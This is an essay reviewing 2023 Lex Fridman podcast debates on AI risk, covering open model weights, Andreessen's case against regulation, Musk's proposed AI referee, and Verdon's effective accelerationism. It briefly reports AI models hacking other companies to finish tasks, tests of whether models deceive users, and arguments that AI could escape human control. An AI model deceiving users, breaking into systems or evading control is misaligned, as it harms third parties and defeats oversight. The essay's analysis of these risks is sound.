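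The claim about safety is based on ordinary software, where openness has a good record. A stranger who finds a flaw in open-source code can show exactly where it is, and users can install a corrected version. Model weights are billions of numbers, and reading them does not reveal a fault in the same way. Outsiders can still learn a lot by experimenting on an open model, and academics who could never afford to train one depend on such releases. But users can retrain an open model to remove its safeguards, and a company cannot recall copies that people have downloaded, so Altman's plan to take a dangerous model offline would not work. GZERO Media's *Why Meta opened up* called Meta's approach high-risk and reported the fear that criminals and foreign adversaries would exploit it.

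How much this matters depends on the model. An open model that writes slightly better spam does limited damage, and defenders can use it too. Defenders' access is less protection if a model can help someone make a biological weapon, because a single successful attacker could do great harm. Zuckerberg partly accepted that the risk depends on the model. He told Fridman that the models of 2023 were nowhere near superintelligence and that releasing them was a good way to learn, but he left open whether to release something close to superintelligence.

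He worried more about immediate harm, such as people using AI for fraud and scams. On extinction, he distinguished intelligence from autonomy. He suggested that the reasoning parts of the human brain serve older drives, and that a machine could be very intelligent without drives of its own. He therefore thought people should be careful about how much autonomy they give it. The distinction is sound, but it offers less protection than it seems to, because customers will pay for a system that can act without supervision. By August 2026, AI models, including one of Meta's, had hacked other companies on at least three occasions.

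Meta's policy has become more cautious. In 2024, Zuckerberg explained that Meta could afford to give models away because it did not depend on selling access to them. By July 2025, he was saying that the company had to be careful about what it chose to open-source (Fortune, 2025).

In August 2026 Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay in favour of open source. Chan and Ortutay (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that Meta announced an open model alongside it, Muse Glimmer, which runs on a personal computer. For the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2, Meta promised only developer access. This division is consistent with what Zuckerberg told Fridman in 2023. It would also suit a company that had fallen behind OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and wanted to protect its best work, so it is hard to know how much of the change is about safety.

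Zuckerberg's main fear in the essay is that a few companies or governments will control superintelligence. Aguirre answered that Meta had no reason to think that it, or anyone, could control such a system, and called on governments to bring about a pause. Spreading AI widely helps against the concentration of control that Zuckerberg fears, but not against the loss of control that worries Aguirre. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future agreed with Zuckerberg that open models matter, partly because the public needs them to defend against AI-assisted hacking. But he objected that if everybody used Meta's models, only Meta would benefit.

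### Andreessen against restrictions

Andreessen published his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* on 6 June and discussed it with Fridman in the episode of 21 June. He predicted that every child would have an infinitely patient AI tutor and every scientist an AI collaborator. He wanted companies of any size to build AI as fast as they could, and opposed any restrictions on open source. In terms of the two-lab game, he denied that a joint pause is worth 3, because he thought everybody would lose the tutors and the medicines while China kept developing AI.

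Andreessen called the fear of extinction a category error. AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, he wrote, and it will not come alive any more than a toaster will. Dwarkesh Patel, who had interviewed both Andreessen and Yudkowsky, disputed this in *Contra Marc Andreessen on AI*. It doesn't matter whether a system is alive if it can pursue a goal, and a chess program defeats people without wanting anything. The toaster is also a poor comparison because Andreessen himself forecast that AI would do original science.

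Andreessen's better argument was that the claims of doom are unscientific. He asked what would prove them false and how anyone would know that the danger was getting close. Yudkowsky's "first critical try" argument does leave his opponents with little to refute. Tegmark similarly told Albergotti that nobody had convincingly refuted Alan Turing's 1951 prediction that machines would take control. But the claim that AI will save the world is no easier to test. Some steps towards catastrophe can be tested on weaker systems, such as whether a model will deceive its users or break into computers to finish a task. The results cannot settle whether a superintelligence would kill everyone, but they should change a reasonable person's estimate of the risk.

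Andreessen also argued that scientists are bad moral judges of their own inventions, using the atomic bomb as his main example. Some physicists on the project passed its secrets to Stalin's government, and the mathematician John von Neumann favoured a pre-emptive attack on the Soviet Union. In the essay, Andreessen quoted von Neumann's remark about J. Robert Oppenheimer, the head of the bomb laboratory, that some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin.

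These are fair examples, and Asilomar is a fair counterexample, but none of them shows whether the scientists' technical forecasts are right. A physicist could be hopeless at politics and still know how large the explosion would be. If inventors are poor judges, people who invest in their inventions are unlikely to be better. Some of Andreessen's distrust also appears in the pause letter, which said that unelected technology leaders must not make these decisions.

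Andreessen used nuclear energy to argue that restrictions do more harm than the technology, a topic that takes up 12 minutes of the episode according to the Lex Fridman Podcast listing. He argued that frightened regulators had stopped America from building reactors that would have given it plentiful clean power. Aguirre draws the opposite lesson. He blames the industry's collapse on the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and the accident largely on poor training and weak safety standards. Both accounts are partly true. Reactor orders were already falling before 1979 as costs rose, partly because of regulation, and the accident then made the public much less willing to accept new plants. AI companies could also suffer from either excessive regulation or poor safety practices.

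Andreessen suspected that some people supported regulation out of self-interest. He compared them to Prohibition-era bootleggers, who profited when sincere Baptists got alcohol banned. The worry about *regulatory capture*, in which established companies shape the rules to keep competitors out, was reasonable, because Altman had asked the US Senate in May to license powerful models. It applies less well to the pause letter, which would have restrained the few leading companies and left small ones alone. Motives can't settle whether to regulate, since Andreessen's own firm stood to profit if there were no rules.

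The sharpest exchange was about violence. Andreessen cited Yudkowsky's airstrike proposal as evidence that someone who really believed everyone was about to die could justify almost anything. Fridman replied that a person can fear extinction and favour only a pause. Soares is an example, since he thought extinction likely and still signed the letter, which asked for a six-month pause. Yudkowsky was writing about governments and did not call for private attacks. Andreessen still had a point that any worldwide ban needs a way to deal with a country that refuses to join, so people who want a ban ought to say how much force they would accept.

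Andreessen has since hardened his position. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published in October 2023, he wrote that deaths are a form of murder if AI could have prevented them but was suppressed. His firm helped fund Leading the Future, a political group set up in 2025 to support candidates who oppose strict AI regulation. The group was campaigning in the 2026 midterm elections.

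## November and December 2023: Musk, Verdon and the evidence about listeners

Andreessen had wanted governments to leave AI companies alone. Musk was running an AI company by November, but he still wanted somebody to inspect such companies. Verdon, the year's last guest, agreed with Andreessen and thought the laws of physics supported their position.

### Musk's referee

Fridman and Musk spent about eight minutes of their 136-minute conversation on who should oversee AI and whether companies should release their models, and nine minutes on video games, according to the timestamps in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*.

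Fridman asked how Musk could help prevent a race to AGI. Musk said he had pushed for oversight for more than a decade, and proposed an objective third party that would act like a referee. Its staff could go into the leading labs, find out what they were doing and voice concerns publicly, even without the power to enforce anything. He asked who would voice those concerns now that Geoffrey Hinton was gone. Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, had left Google that year and warned about AI. Musk did not say how his own company would avoid racing.

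This is a real problem because people inside a lab know what it is building but may lose their jobs if they talk, while people who leave can talk but soon lose touch with the work. A referee could have both access and independence. But without legal power, it would see only what a lab chose to show it, and its warnings would achieve nothing unless customers, staff or governments acted on them. Musk did not say who would appoint the referee, and Fridman did not ask whether xAI, Musk's new AI company, would give it access.

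Musk then spent about five minutes complaining that regulators are absurd. He said officials wanted to know the odds of a SpaceX rocket hitting a shark but refused to share the shark data. He also said they made the company strap a seal to a board and play it sonic booms through headphones. He never explained how his referee would avoid becoming a similar agency.

Musk leaned towards releasing models openly, perhaps after a delay of six months. He gave no reason for the delay, which would give a company time to learn how people misuse a model but would also protect its lead. He added that the code is short and that most of the software work is separating good data from bad, so publishing the weights leaves out much of what another lab would need to rebuild the model.

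### OpenAI, Grok and the call to slow down

Musk traced the founding of OpenAI to arguments with Google co-founder Larry Page, whose house he used to stay at. Google had bought DeepMind and, by Musk's estimate, employed about two-thirds of the world's AI researchers. He said Page did not care about safety and had called him a "speciesist" for favouring humans. Musk helped start OpenAI as a counterweight, provided over $40 million, and recruited the researcher Ilya Sutskever after a struggle with Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Recruiting Sutskever ended Musk's friendship with Page.

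Musk told Fridman that the "open" in OpenAI was supposed to mean open source, and complained that the company had become "closed source for maximum profit". OpenAI answered in March 2024 by publishing old emails. In one from 2016, Sutskever wrote that it would be fine not to share the science as the company got closer to building AI, and Musk replied "Yup".

Musk registered xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed the pause letter. The company released its chatbot, Grok, a few days before the episode. Musk said xAI had trained it on 8,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips and would more than double its computing power every couple of months for a while. xAI had hardly paused, but it did not technically break the letter's terms. Fridman compared Grok with GPT-3.5, a weaker model than GPT-4, and the six months the letter asked for were over.

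Musk wanted Grok to seek the truth, which meant reasoning from physics, checking its conclusions against reality and seldom being "confidently wrong". Engineers can test some of these qualities, but truth-seeking is weaker as a safety plan because a system could understand the world perfectly and still pursue aims that people would hate.

The Lex Fridman Podcast transcript also records a small test of the idea. Fridman had asked Grok what Musk had been wrong about, and Musk disputed two of its answers, about a tweet on Tesla funding and a defamation case. He blamed press coverage in the training data and proposed adding court decisions. He was right that he had won the defamation case. However, an owner who can correct a chatbot's mistakes about him can also remove accurate criticism.

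Grok's later record makes that worry more serious. In May 2025 it brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to its instructions. In July, after another change, it praised Hitler, and xAI apologised. xAI published the weights of the first Grok about four months after launch, but waited about a year after launch to publish those of the second.

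Musk has kept asking for oversight. In August 2024 he supported SB 1047, a California bill on safety precautions for the largest models, while OpenAI and Meta opposed it. In September 2026 he joined Altman and Hassabis in backing Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown. Amodei, who opposes a general pause, outlined a law to bring the slowdown about in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The law would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the labs and let governments block risky training. A lab would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

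The evaluators resemble Musk's referee, but they are backed by a government that could stop a lab. Musk's support is consistent with what he told Fridman. But he also signed the 2023 letter while starting a lab, so his support is weak evidence of what xAI will do without such a law.

### How Forbes found Beff Jezos

When Fridman asked about this tension in Musk's position, Verdon replied, "Look at the actions, not just the words" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*). He took xAI as a sign that Musk, like him, wanted AI companies to keep one another in check.

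Verdon is a French Canadian physicist who worked on quantum computing at Google and left to found Extropic, which designs chips for AI. On Twitter, now X, he was "Beff Jezos", the anonymous co-founder of *effective accelerationism* (e/acc), a movement which holds that faster technological progress, including in AI, is the ethically best course. Its name is a jab at effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good and has many members who worry about AI. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, Verdon announced e/acc in May 2022 and admits the announcement was partly a joke. The movement later attracted Andreessen and Garry Tan, the president of the start-up investor Y Combinator. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* noted that effective altruists also push for AI development, but on a slower timeline.

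On 1 December 2023, Forbes revealed that Verdon was Beff Jezos. Its reporters had compared recordings of Verdon's talks with the voice of Beff Jezos in live audio chats on X. Verdon said they had also searched company filings and his private Facebook account, and had contacted his investors. The reporters told Verdon, who had just reached 50,000 followers, that his identity was of public interest.

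In *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, Mowshowitz (2023) condemned Forbes for revealing Verdon's identity, even though he thought Verdon's policies might kill everyone. He had yet to see anybody defend the decision, but there is a case for it. Verdon told Fridman that executives at AI companies cared what his community thought of their decisions. He was also attacking proposals to regulate AI while building an AI company that he had not disclosed. Verdon replied that anonymity lets people judge ideas on their merits. That is a good reason for anonymity when arguing about physics, but a weaker one when questioning other people's motives.

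### Growth as a law of nature

The physics in Verdon's argument comes from Jeremy England, who studied matter that receives a steady supply of energy from outside. England built on a relation that Gavin Crooks published in 1999. Suppose a process releases an amount of entropy *S* into its surroundings, which is roughly the heat it gives off divided by the temperature. Then, in suitable units,

probability of the reverse process ÷ probability of the forward process = e^(−*S*)

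If *S* is 10, the reverse is about 22,000 times less likely. Matter that gives off a lot of heat while rearranging is therefore unlikely to go back. Over time, other things being equal, it should end up in arrangements that are good at capturing and dissipating energy. England called this *dissipative adaptation*.

Living things are very good at it, and they make copies of themselves that do the same. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which Verdon published under his pseudonym in July 2022, treats evolution as a special case of the principle and intelligence as a faster way of finding resources. Verdon describes companies and states as larger organisms that compete for those resources, and says capitalism directs resources to the useful ones. He concludes that the universe favours growing civilisations, and e/acc wants to help them grow faster.

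Verdon proposed measuring progress on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by how much energy they can use. The first level is as much as reaches the planet from its star, the second is the star's whole output, and the third is a galaxy's. He told Fridman that energy is hard to fake, but that people who maximise pleasure could end up scrolling TikTok forever.

Verdon started the movement because he thought pessimism was spreading and would help cause decline, since people who expect things to get worse build less. This can happen, as when investors who fear a slump stop spending. But a warning can also prevent the harm it describes. Governments banned the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer because scientists' warnings frightened them.

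### From physics to values

The physics supports much less than Verdon's argument requires. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* accepts England's mathematics but points out that it applies only to a system with an outside source of energy. The Earth has one in the Sun, but the universe as a whole has no known outside source, so the result does not show where the universe is heading. Even on a planet, dissipation is only one of four terms in England's equation. The others depend on how close each outcome is to equilibrium, how easily matter can get there and back, and how much the dissipation varies between routes. Nobody can calculate those for a planet without working out its chemistry in detail.

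Sunlight turns into heat whether it lands on a leaf or on bare soil. Mercury, which is small but close to the Sun, receives roughly as much total solar energy as the Earth and has no life. If entropy were the goal, the best use of any lump of matter would be to drop it into a large black hole, which would produce far more entropy than feeding it to bacteria. Verdon could reply that he wants energy put to use and does not care about entropy as such, which is a sensible preference but does not follow from thermodynamics.

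Even if the physics were right, it would describe what tends to happen, while e/acc is about what people ought to do. Verdon compared thermodynamics to gravity, which people must obey whether they believe in it or not, but gravity works without a movement to support it. If people can slow AI down, growth is not a law of that kind, and they need another reason to want it. Verdon told Fridman that he meant a statistical tendency and that nobody was on "stiff rails". People often resist tendencies for good reason. For example, infants died in great numbers until medicine intervened. A reader of the *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the "will of the universe" is that her body should feed new life.

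Verdon argued in a thread on X that people get their values from their culture and that cultures compete, so the values that survive will be those that help their holders grow. This may predict which values become common, but it does not make them right, since an empire can spread its values by killing everyone who disagrees.

The gap matters most on the question of whether a growing civilisation must include humans. The notes declare "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for intelligence, which is close to the view Musk attributed to Page. Mowshowitz concluded that Verdon would accept human extinction, and estimated from surveys that perhaps 15% of people with "e/acc" in their Twitter profiles would too. Yudkowsky thought he and Verdon expected much the same outcomes but disagreed about whether they were good.

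Some of Mowshowitz's readers thought this was unfair. They pointed out that Verdon expects markets to keep AI beneficial and would consider the loss of consciousness bad. On the podcast, he said the most likely future was one in which humans augment themselves with AI. The readers seem right about what he expects, but his principles give no reason to keep people if AI could grow faster without them. The notes also assume, without offering evidence, that conscious AI would outcompete unconscious AI.

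### Verdon's answers on danger

About 40 minutes in, Fridman read Verdon four proposals from a paper by Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others: independent auditors in AI labs, a third of AI research budgets for safety, compulsory precautions for models with dangerous abilities, and liability for foreseeable harm. Verdon was less hostile to them than his movement's jokes suggest. He had already said that whoever deploys an AI system should be liable for what it does, and he expected auditing firms to appear because customers would want them. He called the one-third figure arbitrary and did not address compulsory precautions. The New Atlantis likewise reported that e/acc's founders support work on alignment, which they call "reliability engineering".

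Verdon relied on the market, arguing that customers will not buy an unreliable AI. This addresses harm to the customer but does little for the victims of a cyberattack that the customer wanted. Liability also stops working once the damage exceeds what a company can pay. When Fridman objected that markets suffer from manipulation and poor information, Verdon answered that this was why people needed free speech.

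Fridman also raised an argument by Dan Hendrycks, the head of the Center for AI Safety, that natural selection will favour AIs over humans. Verdon replied that humans are doing the selecting, by running the AIs they find useful, much as their ancestors turned wolves into dogs. But those ancestors could kill a dangerous wolf, so the comparison holds only if people stay in control of AIs, which Hendrycks doubts.

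Verdon's case for variety was more interesting. The notes cite a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher, that the average fitness of a population rises at a rate proportional to the variation in fitness. If all labs worked the same way, competition could not favour better methods. Verdon added an idea from quantum computing, where engineers spread information across many parts so that a local fault cannot destroy it. His example of the opposite was OpenAI, which a few board members had nearly brought down in November. This is a good argument against giving one organisation control of AI, but it works only if faults stay local. Ten labs are safer than one if the danger is that a lab becomes corrupt, but more dangerous if any of them could release something that kills everyone.

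Verdon feared concentrated power above all. Like Andreessen, he suspected the big AI companies of seeking regulatory capture, and he called safety "the perfect cover" for centralising power. He argued that a regulator can always demand a little more certainty, until it has everyone under surveillance. Supporters of regulation need an answer to this argument, since they seldom say how much safety would be enough.

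However, he exaggerated what governments were doing at the time. He warned that President Biden's executive order would require everybody to register their chips, but its reporting rules covered only enormous training runs and computing clusters, far larger than any hobbyist's. The charge of regulatory capture has lasted. Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had made it against Amodei's plan.

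Verdon would not give a p(doom), the probability that AI kills most or all people. He said that small uncertainties grow exponentially in a chaotic system, and that evolution has made people dwell on frightening outcomes. But he also said that physics makes a "better and grander" future statistically likely, and that tyranny was much more probable than the doomers' scenarios. If chaos makes Yudkowsky's forecast worthless, it makes both of these predictions worthless too.

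He was more convincing on fast takeoffs. After nearly a decade of applying AI to physical matter, he thought people underestimated how many experiments or compute-intensive simulations an AI would need before it could build something like nanobots. This is a good reason to expect delays wherever an AI has to learn from the physical world. The argument is less reassuring about hacking, where an AI can see the result of an attempt within seconds.

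According to Mowshowitz, Verdon rejected a debate with Dwarkesh Patel and had backed out of one with Hendrycks. He did debate Connor Leahy, the head of the AI safety company Conjecture, in a long conversation that the show Machine Learning Street Talk published in February 2024. He had an easier time with sympathetic hosts such as the investor Joe Lonsdale, who introduced e/acc in *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement* as a counterforce to the "degrowth and doomer movements". Extropic announced its first hardware in October 2025.

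### What is known about listeners

Americans became more worried about AI in 2023. In December 2022, the Pew Research Center found that 38% of about 11,000 adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. By August 2023, the share in a similar sample was 52%. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,415 adults in May, 61% thought that AI could threaten civilisation. But many people were uneasy before any of the seven episodes came out. In January, Monmouth University found that 55% of 805 adults were at least somewhat worried that AI could one day threaten the existence of the human race, compared with 44% in 2015.

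None of these polls measured the effect of Fridman's show, and the rise in Pew's figures coincided with GPT-4, the pause letter and months of news coverage. The 14-point rise represents about 36 million American adults. Even if each of the 6.65 million YouTube views of Altman's episode came from a different American who became worried because of it, the episode would account for less than a fifth of the rise. Pew's August poll was also too early to show any effect of the Musk or Verdon episodes.

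In another Pew survey, of 5,132 adults in December 2022, about half had listened to a podcast in the past year. Among listeners who heard news on podcasts, 87% expected it to be mostly accurate. That trust doesn't show that a guest can change listeners' minds about extinction. An experiment could test this by playing an episode to a randomly chosen group and comparing their views with those of people who had not heard it. No such experiment on Fridman's interviews appears to have been published, nor any survey that counts how many people entered AI safety because of them.

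The day before he interviewed Verdon, Fridman ran a poll on X asking for people's p(doom). According to the podcast transcript, the answers split between people who thought doom very likely and people who thought it very unlikely. The respondents chose to take part, so the poll is weak evidence about his whole audience, but those who answered showed no sign of having converged after a year of these conversations.

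Other people may have learned about the guests only from the press, which did not always report what they said about AI. In a story about billionaires and space, Fortune quoted Verdon telling Fridman that he was in favour of billionaires because their wealth was a kind of "proof-of-stake voting". Some cryptocurrencies use this system to give more say to people who hold more coins.
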